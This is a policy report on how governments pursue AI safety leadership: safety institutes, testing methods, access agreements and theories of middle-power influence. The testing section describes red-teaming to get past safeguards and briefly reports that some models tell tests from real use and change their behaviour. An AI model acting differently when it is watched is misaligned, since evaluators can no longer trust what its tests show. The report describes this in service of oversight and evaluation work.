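# National Strategies for AI Safety Leadership and the Role of Domestic AI Industry

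## Who builds frontier AI and how governments came to test it

Since 2023, several governments have tried to lead the world on AI safety, which means understanding and preventing harm from artificial intelligence. They have founded institutes that test the most capable AI models, signed agreements with the companies that build those models, and hosted summits. Most of the leading companies are American or Chinese. Britain, which has the best-known institute, builds very few such models, as do Japan, Canada, Singapore and most of the other countries that founded institutes after it. It is unclear what these countries gain from this work, or whether their tests change any decisions at companies in San Francisco.

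### Frontier models and the companies that train them

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability available at the time. Current ones write software, answer questions in biology and law, and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Because the definition is relative, a model that was at the frontier in 2024 no longer is. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which set out the plan for Britain's institute, acknowledges that the term is contested. The plan also covered narrower systems with a high potential for harm.

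Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, says that it chooses to test systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones on general tasks. As a rough guide, the staff look at how much computing power went into training, because more of it has tended to bring more ability. They concede that this could miss dangerous systems.

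Companies build nearly all frontier models. The AI Index, a yearly statistical survey from Stanford University, counts "notable" models from a list that the research group Epoch AI compiles by hand. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the Index, attributes 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 to industry alone and one to academia alone. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. The United States had 50, China 30 and South Korea 5, while Canada, France, Hong Kong and Britain had one each. Updated figures from Stanford HAI put the United States at 59 and China at 35.

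These counts can include models that are not frontier models, because Epoch AI lists models for historical significance or frequent citation as well as for advancing the state of the art. The list of frontier developers, the companies that train frontier models, is shorter, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind near the top. A developer's nationality can also be hard to assign. Google DeepMind is based in London, but an American company owns it, and the Index lists its models under Google. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Z.ai often publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with enough computing power can download and run the models.

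### Why a government would want to test first

Developers test their own models and have a commercial interest in favorable results. When the UK government argued for an AI safety institute in 2023, it pointed out that companies did most of the testing of the most advanced systems themselves, without a common standard, and that outsiders could not verify any of it. Outsiders now have less information than they did then. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of their largest models or of the data used to train them.

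Governments also have knowledge that companies lack. To judge whether a model's advice on a nerve agent would help a poisoner, a tester needs to know how such weapons work and where amateurs go wrong, and much of that knowledge is secret. This is probably the best argument for a state tester over a private one, but it does not apply to every risk. A university or a non-profit could study biased career advice as well as a government could.

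Governments also need warning of new AI capabilities before release so that they have time to prepare. The British institute's founding mission was to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI. The AI Safety Institute (2024) measured one such advance in microbiology, where accuracy on 101 questions rose from about 5% to 60% across a series of language models from 2021 to 2023.

Timing also matters for the developer, because once a model is public, users can exploit any flaw the testers missed. The company can still fix the flaw if it runs the model on its own computers, but it cannot recall the copies if it has published the weights.

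### How a safety institute works

A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI and studies its risks. AISI has described its procedure in some detail, which makes it a good example.

The institute first obtains a model. It needs nobody's permission if the model is already on sale or has downloadable weights. Testing a model before the developer releases it (pre-release testing) requires the developer's cooperation, which in Britain began as a pledge from the companies. Developers usually cooperate through a testing agreement, a normally voluntary document under which a developer lets a government body test its models.

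The kind of access a developer gives testers matters as much as whether it gives any. Commercial chatbots refuse many dangerous requests, so testers who see only the commercial version can learn how often it refuses, but not what it could do for someone who got past the refusals. AISI therefore asks for a second version that has not been trained to refuse, the ability to switch off other safeguards, and the means to train the model further. It also asks for regular talks with the company's own testers. A promise of "access" may or may not include seeing inside the model. *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 article on the OECD's AI policy site, distinguishes black-box access, where testers send questions and read answers, from white-box access, where they can also examine the model's inner workings.

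Testers then examine what the model can do and, separately, how hard it is to get it to help someone who would misuse it. The AI Security Institute uses four main methods.

- Automated question sets cover a great deal of ground quickly. A second AI model marks the answers against a scheme that human experts have written.
- Agent tasks give the model tools and a goal that takes many steps, such as finding a hidden piece of text inside a target computer system.
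- Red-teaming puts human experts in front of the model for long sessions, in which they try to draw out dangerous help or break the safeguards.
- Uplift studies compare people who attempt a task with the model's help against people who have only existing tools such as a search engine.

In 2024, AISI was piloting a scheme that began with automated tests, which took a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. A worrying result would lead to one to two weeks of closer manual work, and a large jump in ability would justify several weeks of expert red-teaming and perhaps an uplift study. Because a release date may be close, the staff write the experiments and a draft of the report before they receive the model.

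A low score is hard to interpret because the model may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the right prompt, tool or extra training to bring it out. AISI does not claim to draw out as much as a determined attacker could. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for the scientific survey chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says that some models can now also tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. Getting a model to explain how to make a toxin therefore shows that it can, but failing to do so is weaker evidence that it can't, because someone else might succeed.

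The institute reports to the developer, ideally before release, and informs its own government. The developer then decides what to do. The AI Safety Institute (AISI) is not a regulator, does not certify any system as "safe", and takes no responsibility for release decisions. AISI explained that it publishes only some of its results and keeps details of its methods confidential so that nobody can prepare a model for the test.

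Other bodies of this kind have different jobs. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, regulates general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act and can request information from developers and impose penalties. The American institute relies on voluntary agreements, but NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* also lists among its tasks assessing adversaries' AI systems and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

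### From a taskforce to a network, 2023 to 2026

In April 2023 the British government announced a taskforce on frontier AI. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic promised it early access to their models, according to Kore and Dhawan's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*. That November Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, and turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The United States announced its own institute the same month, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. By July 2024 Japan, Canada and Singapore had institutes too. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union announced an international network of these institutes (the Network), which first met in San Francisco in November. That month the British and American institutes published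 the results of a joint pre-release test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Governments then dropped the word "safety" from the names of these bodies. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. According to NIST (2025), the US Commerce Secretary announced in June that the American institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In December the Network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that they have followed the order unevenly. The American institute is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though NIST still uses "CAISI"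 on many of its pages. The British institute has kept its name, but the government's website now places it in the Cabinet Office, while the institute itself still lists the science department as its home. In 2026 there were also disputes over which governments may test the strongest models, and on whose terms.

### Access, findings and influence

People can mean quite different things when they say a country leads on AI safety. Marta Granados Hernández, a Google-sponsored policy fellow, argued in a 2026 opinion piece for CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, that Britain leads. Granados Hernández based this partly on three claims: AISI was the only non-American body that Anthropic allowed to judge Claude Mythos, a model the company had thought too dangerous to release; governments, companies and researchers depend on AISI's evaluations of more than 30 models; and AISI found more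 than a dozen flaws in OpenAI's GPT-5, all of which OpenAI fixed before release.

The Mythos case concerns access, meaning a government body's ability to test a model or receive non-public information about it. Others' reliance on AISI's evaluations concerns findings, meaning results and methods that other people use. The GPT-5 repairs are included to suggest influence, meaning a change in a decision by a developer or another government. To count as influence, the change must be one that would not otherwise have happened, which is hard to establish.

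Suppose that an American developer gives a foreign institute two weeks to test an unreleased model. The institute belongs to a middle power, a country with economic and diplomatic influence that cannot match the United States or China in AI. On the eighth day, its testers find a prompt that makes the model give detailed help with growing a dangerous virus. They tell the developer, which blocks it within days and releases the model on schedule. A minister from the institute's country then announces that the institute has made the world safer.

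When a developer repairs a flaw that a government institute reported, the institute may have influenced the release. But if the developer's own red team had found the same flaw a week earlier and already written the repair, the model would have reached the public in the same state without the institute. The country would have had access and a correct, important finding, but no influence on that decision. If the red team had found the flaw but managers had planned to release the model anyway and fix it a month later, and the institute's report changed their minds, the institute would have gained the public a month of protection. Outsiders would see the same test, report, repair and release in both cases. Only the developer's internal records, or a candid account from someone who was there, could distinguish them.

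A list of repaired flaws can also understate a tester's influence. A company that expects a competent outside tester may work harder on its safeguards beforehand, so the tester finds little. AISI's staff have this in mind when they describe independent testing as an incentive to "best efforts at improving safety". A government may also have influence without special access, by passing a law or by publishing a test of a model that anybody can download.

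Kore and Dhawan suggest judging institutes partly by "observable changes" in how AI companies build their models. That is a sensible place to start, but an institute may not have caused the changes, since developers also face pressure from customers, courts, journalists and their own staff.

No single kind of evidence resolves this difficulty. Theoretical arguments can identify ways a country without frontier developers might influence those who have them, but not how often countries use them. Figures on companies, computing power, budgets and staff can show whether testing capacity goes with a large domestic AI industry, but there are too few institutes to determine why from the figures. Strategy documents record what governments say they want, and agreements and laws set out what an institute may request or require. Test records are the most direct evidence, since they can show when a problem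 was found and when it was fixed. The access disputes of 2026 are also useful because a refusal by a developer or government reveals who had the power to grant access. Follow-up on summit pledges can show which ones companies and governments kept. Economic data can show whether investment and jobs arrived after a country took up safety work, but it is much harder to establish from such data that the safety work caused them.

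## Arguments about where a country's influence over AI safety comes from

If the American developer in the example above had refused to fix the flaw, the institute's government would have needed another source of influence. It might have legal authority over the company, a large market it could close to the company, or experts whose help the company still wants. It might host talks between the US and Chinese governments, or be home to the only firm that makes a machine the chip industry needs. Of these, only legal authority over the company itself requires a country to have frontier developers of its own.

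### Authority over developers at home

One argument is that a country's influence over AI safety comes from its legal power over AI developers. A government can tax the companies on its soil, demand their records or order them to stop. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery* (2026), Anton Leicht points out that the US government could expropriate the leading labs or shut down AI development. By Leicht's count, 193 countries have no frontier developer to tax or regulate. A home government can also decide which foreigners may use a model, as the US government did more than once in 2026. If this argument is right, a foreign institute can test an unreleased American model only as long as the US government does not object.

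A government that could stop a release may never want to. Jurisdiction therefore better predicts which governments can refuse access than which ones make models safer. The theory that influence comes from jurisdiction would be weaker if American developers regularly changed their models for foreign governments while ignoring their own, or kept working with foreign testers after the US government had told them to stop.

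Britain is a borderline case. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) surveys the rules of places, including Britain, that it classifies as hosting no frontier developer. A British law could presumably reach Google DeepMind's London offices and staff, but its American parent could move the work elsewhere.

### Market size and the Brussels effect

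A country without AI developers may still have influence through its customers. The legal scholar Anu Bradford popularized the term "Brussels effect" for cases in which the European Union's rules become the worldwide norm. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, describes two forms of the effect. In the de facto form, companies apply the EU standard everywhere because running one version of a product is cheaper than running two. In the de jure form, other governments copy the law. Both happened with the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation. Apple and Google adopted its standards for their global markets, and lawmakers in California and Brazil drew on it.

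Besides a large market, the effect requires a regulator with the skill and will to write and enforce demanding rules. Companies must also have little ability to take their business elsewhere (Bradford's "inelasticity") and find it hard or expensive to make a separate version for the regulated market (her "non-divisibility").

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, examined both forms for the EU's AI Act while it was still a proposal, and Crum counts them among those most confident that the Act would have worldwide impact. Much of the argument since then has been about divisibility, or whether companies can limit the changes they make for EU rules to the EU market. Schwab and colleagues report two opposing views. Christoph argues that companies had to rebuild their data systems to satisfy the GDPR, whereas they can sell the same trained model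 everywhere and vary only the paperwork. Iradukunda holds that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself, so customizing it for each market would cost too much.

For frontier safety, Iradukunda seems to have the stronger argument. A company cannot protect a model's weights from theft only for its European customers, and once it has tested whether a model can help with weapons, the results apply to all users. It could still run a stricter filter for European users or write a fuller risk report for Brussels. Christoph also makes an exception for frontier models, because European rules might eventually require changes to the model itself, so the two writers are closer than they first appear. If a developer sold a safer version in Europe and a less safe one elsewhere at little extra cost, that would show that both had underestimated how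 divisible safety measures are.

Other governments have copied the AI Act less than its sponsors hoped. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* lists laws modelled on the EU's in Peru and drafts in Canada and Brazil. South Korea passed its own framework law, which applies its strictest rules to fewer models. The EU's strictest class is for models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. South Korea's threshold is ten times higher, and a model must also be state of the art and meet a test of severity.

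Crum expects regulators facing the same uncertainty to watch one another's results and borrow what works, a looser form of influence than the Brussels effect. That would suit a small country with a good testing method. It would also suit Britain. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman observe in *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) that Britain does not have America's direct influence over the industry, the EU's power to shape markets or China's economic weight.

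### Expertise that developers lack

Ritchie and colleagues think Britain does have people with recognized expertise in building and governing AI, across industry, universities and government. A developer short of such expertise has a reason to invite testers in even if no law requires it. Government testers are more useful still because they have classified knowledge of weapons, and most companies would rather learn that their models give dangerous answers before release than after.

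This kind of influence works by informing the developer, so it can change a decision if the developer is willing to act on the information. If the developer refuses, the institute can do little except tell its own government or the public. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied have set up a body to evaluate AI, but only the EU AI Office has powers to act on what it finds. Schwab and colleagues attribute the other bodies' lack of powers to how governments wrote their mandates, which suggests that governments could grant those powers. But a developer that volunteers its models for testing may become less willing once a bad result can lead to a penalty.

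The theory also depends on the expertise being scarce. The US government has its own weapons secrets, and developers can hire specialists. If company staff and private testers regularly found the same flaws as a foreign institute, the developer would lose nothing by ending the arrangement.

### Neutrality and the power to convene

*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) argues that some countries gain influence because nobody can fully inspect an advanced model. The US and Chinese governments cannot verify each other's claims about their AI. Reading a model's weights would not solve this, since even its developers often cannot trace why it gives a particular answer. Drug regulators do not know exactly how every drug works either, so they came to rely on clinical trials, staged approvals and later monitoring. If AI oversight develops the same way, authority would pass to whoever runs audits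 and certification that both governments trust. Tran suggests that this role could go to "technological swing states", capable countries on working terms with both powers.

Tran gives three examples. South Korea delays and hedges. It depends on China as a customer for its chips and on the United States as an ally, and it obtained American waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese plants with US equipment. Singapore cooperates with each power on selected subjects and offers audit and certification schemes that companies from any bloc can use. India tries to shift the discussion, as it did at the 2023 G20 summit in New Delhi by emphasizing development and inclusion over precaution. The theory most needs an example of the US or Chinese government relying on a third country to check the other's frontier models, and none of these cases provides one. The Korean waivers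 were also fragile because they depended on the US executive. In mid-2025, the Trump administration signaled that it might revoke them.

A country can host talks on AI safety more easily than it can certify models. A House of Lords committee proposed in 2018 that Britain convene a summit on the ethics of AI, and both the United States and China signed the declaration at Bletchley five years later. The London think tank Chatham House's comment *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) suggests Switzerland, Singapore and Britain as hosts for private channels in an AI-related cyber crisis. The Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* urges middle powers to keep drawing both superpowers into cooperation on safety through academic exchanges and non-governmental organizations.

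The United States and China may not need a host, though. In May 2026 they said they would reopen their own intergovernmental talks on AI safety. If those talks produce agreements without a broker, the case for having one becomes much weaker. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives brokers no special role. The two countries would be the first members of its governing council, and each would make its own efforts to verify that others comply.

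### Chipmaking machines and other inputs

Some middle powers supply things that AI developers cannot do without. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) cites ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures chips for Nvidia, and South Korean companies make more than half of the world's memory chips.

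Forethought, a research group, has published a plan for middle powers to use their role in supplying chips as leverage. They would promise chips in return for access to frontier AI, host data centers for AI developers and buy shares in those companies. If the US government still denied them access, they would threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. The plan includes "kill switches" that would let allies destroy American data centers if the US broke the deal. Middle powers that kept this leverage could also press for a slowdown in AI development. Forethought concedes that the threat to supply China is well outside what governments would currently consider.

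*Middle power AI agency* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, describes the same dependence but advises against using it to apply pressure, because that would invite a confrontation. The US government could respond with conditions on advanced chips and cloud contracts, and American export rules already cover some equipment that foreign companies make with US technology. Liu (2026) notes in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* that South Korea built up its own suppliers after Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to it in 2019. If that case is typical, a country can make such a threat only once or twice before its customers find an alternative.

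Evidence on this theory will be hard to collect because a country whose threat succeeds doesn't have to carry it out. If the Netherlands or South Korea lost access to frontier models as quickly, and for as long, as countries with nothing to withhold, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

### Leicht's case against steering from outside

Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, doubts most of these routes. Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (2026) addresses safety advocates who see middle powers as a way to affect AI development in the United States and China. Leicht thinks this idea was always doubtful and is now untenable.

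Leicht argues that foreign rules last longest when mid-level officials write them quietly and companies build their compliance systems before politicians take much notice. Leicht suggests that the GDPR succeeded in this way. AI rules can no longer be made so quietly, because governments now regard AI as strategic and the US administration watches who regulates American technology companies. Leicht considers the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice well designed, but expects that if any part of it became a real burden, the developer would enlist the US administration and escape it. On this account, treaties would work no better, since the United Nations has no power over a major country that objects.

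Leicht also thinks that middle powers' attempts to influence AI safety do harm. In the United States, opponents can dismiss safety measures as a European import. In the middle powers, ministers with little leverage to spare have reason to distrust advisers who would use it for the whole world's benefit. Leicht adds that many safety advocates were unenthusiastic about building more computing power in Europe, partly because they feared adding another competitor to the race, and that this put them at odds with their own governments' interests.

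Leicht argues that middle powers should work on defenses against misuse, on protecting workers and tax revenue, and on keeping the world stable while AI advances. Leicht reasons that the EU cannot regulate the models, so if it is worried, it would have to pay for defenses. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, similarly see adapting frontier AI to government and the economy as a race that middle powers could lead. Leicht sees one way a middle power might affect AI development again, which is by first becoming strong through pursuing its own interests.

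Leicht's examples are laws, treaties and threats, which are all ways to force a developer to act against its will. They are much weaker evidence about the influence of an institute whose help the developer has asked for. The claim about lost credibility is based on Leicht's reading of politics in Washington and Europe, and could be tested with a survey of officials.

Schwab and colleagues examined the skeptical case by reviewing what middle powers have enacted or drafted, and found that these governments have largely made the change Leicht recommends. Most of the provisions concern government purchasing, public services, online platforms and financial firms, and few place duties on model developers. This fits the view that middle powers cannot reach developers, but a count of legal provisions cannot show whether any developer changed its behavior. The clearest counterexample to Leicht would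 be a frontier developer that altered a model because of a middle power's rule, despite US government objections.

### Coordination, pooling and a collective halt

Chatham House's comment on cyber threats accepts that the next leap in capability is unlikely to come from outside the United States or China. It says other countries can either align with one of them or coordinate with each other. Aligning with one of them may bring benefits, but it does not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis. Chatham House therefore wants middle powers to use the existing Network of institutes to share warnings and support cross-border response teams, and to bargain with developers as a bloc. The bloc would have something to offer because developers want customers to trust them and don't want the world's computer systems disrupted.

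A bloc lasts only if its members refuse better deals offered to them individually. When Chatham House made this proposal, Britain already had access to Claude Mythos and most governments did not. Britain therefore would have had the least to gain from joint bargaining, although its expertise would have made it the most useful member.

Brookings focuses more on capacity. Under its "modular sovereignty" proposal, Europe, Japan, South Korea and others would share what needs scale, such as large training runs, computing power and testing, while each country keeps control of how it uses the results. Brookings sees the best opportunity in AI for factories, hospitals, power grids and other critical systems, where buyers may care more about who controls a product than about its price. Governments would commit part of their purchasing to the shared effort, and EU public authorities alone spend about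 2 trillion euros a year on goods, services and works.

Purchasing on that scale could give middle powers a say on safety if governments asked every supplier for the same evidence of testing. They would not need to own a frontier developer or persuade the US government to sign anything. But the plan's weak point is hardware. Japan's Noetra project, which Brookings recommends as a starting point, intends to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors and so remains exposed to American controls. The US government may also object. Brookings cites a draft State Department letter, which Reuters reported in August 2026, about Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains. The draft says members cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with those of the United States.

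Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organizations, want middle powers to stop the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Their summary, *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, warns that whoever first automates AI research could gain a lead that nobody can close. A middle power could ally itself with a superpower and hope that the winner respects its sovereignty, a strategy they call the "Vassal's Wager", but it would still have little control over whether the superpower's AI caused human extinction. They conclude that most middle powers have an interest in preventing anyone from building superintelligence.

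Under the proposed agreement, members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. As a non-member pursued more dangerous research, members would jointly move from tighter export controls to sanctions, embargoes and complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they could treat the research as an imminent attack and claim a right of self-defense. The agreement would take effect once its signatories had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population, so that the first to sign would not bear the costs alone. Staying out would become more expensive as more countries joined, and eventually one superpower might join to isolate the other.

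Leicht praises the proposal for its honesty about what stopping the superpowers would take, but thinks this honesty shows that it would fail, because it has no off-ramps, it needs agreement among countries with very different politics, and each of them could gain a lot by defecting. Leicht also objects that it would threaten an ally's critical digital infrastructure. Even if no government adopted the plan, Leicht expects its prominence to offend middle powers, which would see their interests sacrificed, and Americans, who would see foreigners bypassing American voters.

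The proposal partly addresses defection by having members act in unison, which would spread any retaliation across them, but the US government could still offer one of them an attractive deal to leave. The EU, Japan, South Korea, Britain, Canada and Australia easily exceed 20% of world GDP, but they have less than a tenth of the world's people, so they would need India or several other populous countries to meet the population threshold. Conjecture and ControlAI acknowledge that even complete isolation may not deter a superpower that believes it is close to superintelligence. So far the EU, Japan and South Korea have joined Pax Silica, which is some evidence that they prefer working with the United States to confronting it.

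### Chatham House's four routes

Chatham House's February 2026 paper recommends four ways for a middle power to gain more control over AI: specialize, align, share or hedge. The paper is mainly about access to AI and its use, so readers have to infer how these strategies would affect a country's influence over AI safety.

A country that specializes becomes indispensable in one part of the supply chain, as the Netherlands has with ASML. Chatham House advises such countries to trade their specialty for guaranteed long-term access to advanced models. Such a deal could include the right to test models before release. Safety testing could itself be a specialty, and Britain is close to having that specialty, but developers can manage without outside testers more easily than without chips.

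Alignment means committing to one superpower's technology in return for access and investment. The United Arab Emirates used its capital and energy to become the first foreign partner in the American Stargate data center project. An aligned country may see new models early, but it may also have to accept its partner's standards. Publishing test results that embarrassed its partner would also be risky.

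Some countries pool their money, computing power and rules, as EU members do. This probably gives them the most say over AI safety, because together they can set conditions for a large market. But members must trust one another and keep to common decisions, which Chatham House thinks may be easier for smaller groups.

A country that hedges, such as Japan or Singapore, buys from several suppliers and builds its own systems only where independence is essential. Its experts can compare models from different countries. This approach is more complex, however, and may make every supplier's government suspicious.

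Hedging against dependence on foreign AI protects buyers better than it protects institutes that test unreleased models. *Import Imperatives* (Leicht) identifies three risks of relying on foreign AI: the supplier may raise its prices, ration its computing power or cut the customer off. Having several suppliers helps with prices and rationing, and a less capable model from a close ally provides some cover against a cut-off. An institute that loses access to an unreleased model has no such fallback, because no other company can supply that model.

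### Whether home developers help or hinder

A government has legal power over frontier developers based in its country, and its officials can also meet the engineers, recruit some of them and hear about new models early. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Chatham House calls Britain's failure to keep the company out of foreign ownership a major strategic loss.

The same government has a reason to go easy on its developers, since it wants their taxes, jobs and military usefulness. Crum notes that since Donald Trump's re-election the US government has identified closely with the interests of American technology companies and pushed back against EU enforcement. National champions can also distort a government's judgment even if they are not at the frontier. Leicht describes ministers who have invested a few hundred million in a domestic model, hear that it is going well, and put off securing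 access to better ones.

Schwab and colleagues found a pattern that fits this worry. Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have drafted some of the most demanding duties for AI developers in the sample, while countries with more developed AI industries tend to prefer voluntary approaches. But the evidence is thin. None of the four bills has become law, and a government without AI companies of its own gives up little by drafting strict rules for them. The EU has more binding provisions than anyone else in the sample, even though it is home to Mistral. Schwab and colleagues say their survey cannot establish whether ambition and industry are inversely related.

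Rivals may find a country's test results easier to believe if it has no frontier developers of its own to protect. This is much of the appeal of Tran's swing states. But such a country may still be lenient with foreign developers because it wants their data centers, their offices and early access to their models. Its alliances also affect whether rivals trust it. The Chinese government, for example, is unlikely to see Britain as neutral between China and the United States merely because British companies train few frontier models.

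Published test results could help show whether government institutes are lenient toward domestic AI developers. That worry would look exaggerated if AISI reported weaknesses in Google DeepMind's models as readily as in Anthropic's, and CAISI reported them in American models as readily as in Chinese ones.

### What each theory predicts about access

The theories disagree about which governments should get to test frontier models and how secure that access is.

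| Source of influence | Who gets access | Whether it can be withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Authority at home | The developer's own government, and others with its consent | Yes, whenever the home government chooses |
| Market size | Governments whose customers the developer cannot afford to lose | With difficulty, unless the regulator gives way |
| Expertise | Institutes that find what developers miss | Yes, once the developer can get the same help elsewhere |
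| Neutrality | Countries that both superpowers trust | Yes, if either loses trust or they deal directly |
| Supply-chain inputs | Countries that supply chips or chipmaking equipment | Only at a high cost, until buyers find another supplier |
| Leicht's skeptical view | Countries that the US government and developers favor | Yes, and a weak middle power can do little about it |

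## AI industry and safety capacity compared across countries

Britain budgets about eight times as much for its safety institute as the United States does for CAISI, although private investors put nearly fifty times as much into American AI companies as into British ones. These differences are large enough that most disputes about the figures would not change the overall contrast. Comparisons among other countries are less reliable because the published budgets cover different years and tasks.

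### Investment, companies and models

The table below uses 2025 figures from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Private investment means venture capital, private equity and similar financing for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. It excludes acquisitions, stock market listings and large companies' spending on their own AI work. The model counts come from Epoch AI's list of notable models, and the data center counts come from Cloudscene. A dash means the relevant chart does not list the country.

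| Country | Private AI investment ($ billion) | Newly funded AI companies | Notable models | Data centers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 285.9 | 1,953 | 50 | 5,427 |
| China | 12.4 | 161 | 30 | 449 |
| Britain | 5.9 | 172 | 1 | 523 |
| France | 4.4 | 84 | 1 | 322 |
| Canada | 4.3 | 79 | 1 | 337 |
| India | 4.1 | 108 | – | 153 |
| Germany | 3.9 | 92 | – | 529 |
| Australia | 2.5 | 38 | – | 314 |
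| Singapore | 1.8 | 49 | – | – |
| South Korea | 1.8 | 59 | 5 | – |
| Japan | 1.1 | 56 | – | 222 |

The American lead depends heavily on a few enormous deals. OpenAI raised $40 billion in a single round, more than the year's total for China and Europe combined. Further down the ranking, France, Canada, India and Germany are so close that one large funding round could change their order. The order also changes over a longer period. Australia was ahead of Singapore, South Korea and Japan in 2025, but it has attracted less funding than any of them since 2013.

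South Korea's rank depends heavily on the measure used. It is near the bottom of the table by private investment but third by notable models. LG's research arm released four such models in 2025, most of the country's total, and a conglomerate can fund that work without raising venture capital.

Other measures produce different leaders. China is ahead of the United States in AI publications, citations and patent grants, according to Stanford HAI, while Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers and developers per head. Singapore also ranks far above the United States, which is 24th, in the share of people who use generative AI. Investment and models are probably more relevant measures of a country's influence over frontier developers, since people in Singapore can use a chatbot that their government has no say over.

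The model counts also differ by source. Brookings, citing South Korea's science ministry, gives the higher totals mentioned earlier for the United States (59) and China (35), and puts South Korea at eight instead of five. Both sets of figures come from Epoch AI. Stanford HAI used a copy of the list from February 12, 2026, and Epoch AI keeps adding older models as it finds them, so the higher figures probably come from a later count. Both sets rank the three countries in the same order, but South Korea's total is 60% higher in the second, probably because older models were added to the list rather than because new ones were trained.

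### How to classify Google DeepMind

Britain's figures depend a good deal on which countries get credit for Google DeepMind's models. Stanford HAI credits a model to every country where an author's institution is based, so a model by researchers in London and California could count once for Britain and once for the United States.

In practice the rule does little to raise Britain's count. Britain was credited with only one notable model in 2025, so at most one of Google's 12, which include DeepMind's, counted as British. If all 12 had counted, Britain would have had 12 or 13 and ranked third, well ahead of South Korea.

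Other compilers of Epoch AI's data count models by country differently. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) assigns each system to the country of its authors' primary organization, so a model developed jointly in London and California would count for only one country. The writer Dror Poleg splits such a model equally between the countries involved and weights it by the computing power used in training. With that weighting, the United States and China account for nearly all of the total.

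The weighting matters because the lists include many small models. Our World in Data's threshold is 10²³ computing operations, a hundredth of the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Training a model with 10²³ operations can cost as little as a few hundred thousand dollars. A country could therefore move up this ranking without producing any models near the frontier.

It makes more sense to list DeepMind separately, as an American-owned company based in Britain, than to count it entirely under either country. DeepMind employs people in Britain, which gives AISI a local pool to recruit from. According to AISI, its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. But DeepMind's parent company in California has the final say over DeepMind's models, including who may test them.

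The question hardly arises with private investment figures, which omit DeepMind because a subsidiary funded by its parent has no funding rounds to record. The omission is large, since Google's capital spending passed $150 billion in 2025. Brookings expects five American companies, including Google's parent, to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. That is more than twice the private investment in AI companies worldwide in 2025.

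### Chinese state money

China certainly spends more on AI than the $12.4 billion figure, because its government also invests through guidance funds, which are state-run funds meant to earn a return while serving the government's priorities. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Private investors put in $131.8 billion between 2013 and 2025, so the state may well have been the larger investor.

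The effect on the comparison depends on when the funds spent the money. Spread evenly over the 24 years, it is about $7.7 billion a year. With that added to China's private total for 2025, American private investment would still be 14 times as large. If the funds had spent all of it in the last ten years of the period and kept up that pace afterward, American private investment would be about nine times as large. China is second to the United States in either case, so its undercounted spending matters more for claims about the size of the gap than for a ranking.

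The US government also funds AI, through contracts and grants that Stanford HAI estimates at about $20.4 billion between 2013 and 2024. This is small next to private investment, and adding it would widen the American lead over China only slightly.

### Computing power by owner and by location

Frontier developers need very large numbers of specialized chips, so a country's share of the world's computing power is another rough measure of its industry. *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a summary by the Japanese bank MUFG, puts the United States' share of frontier AI computing power at about 75%, China's at 15%, the EU's at less than 5% and everyone else's at 5%. It credits Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's current share at around 11%, based on Epoch AI's records of chip ownership and measured by the electricity the chips need.

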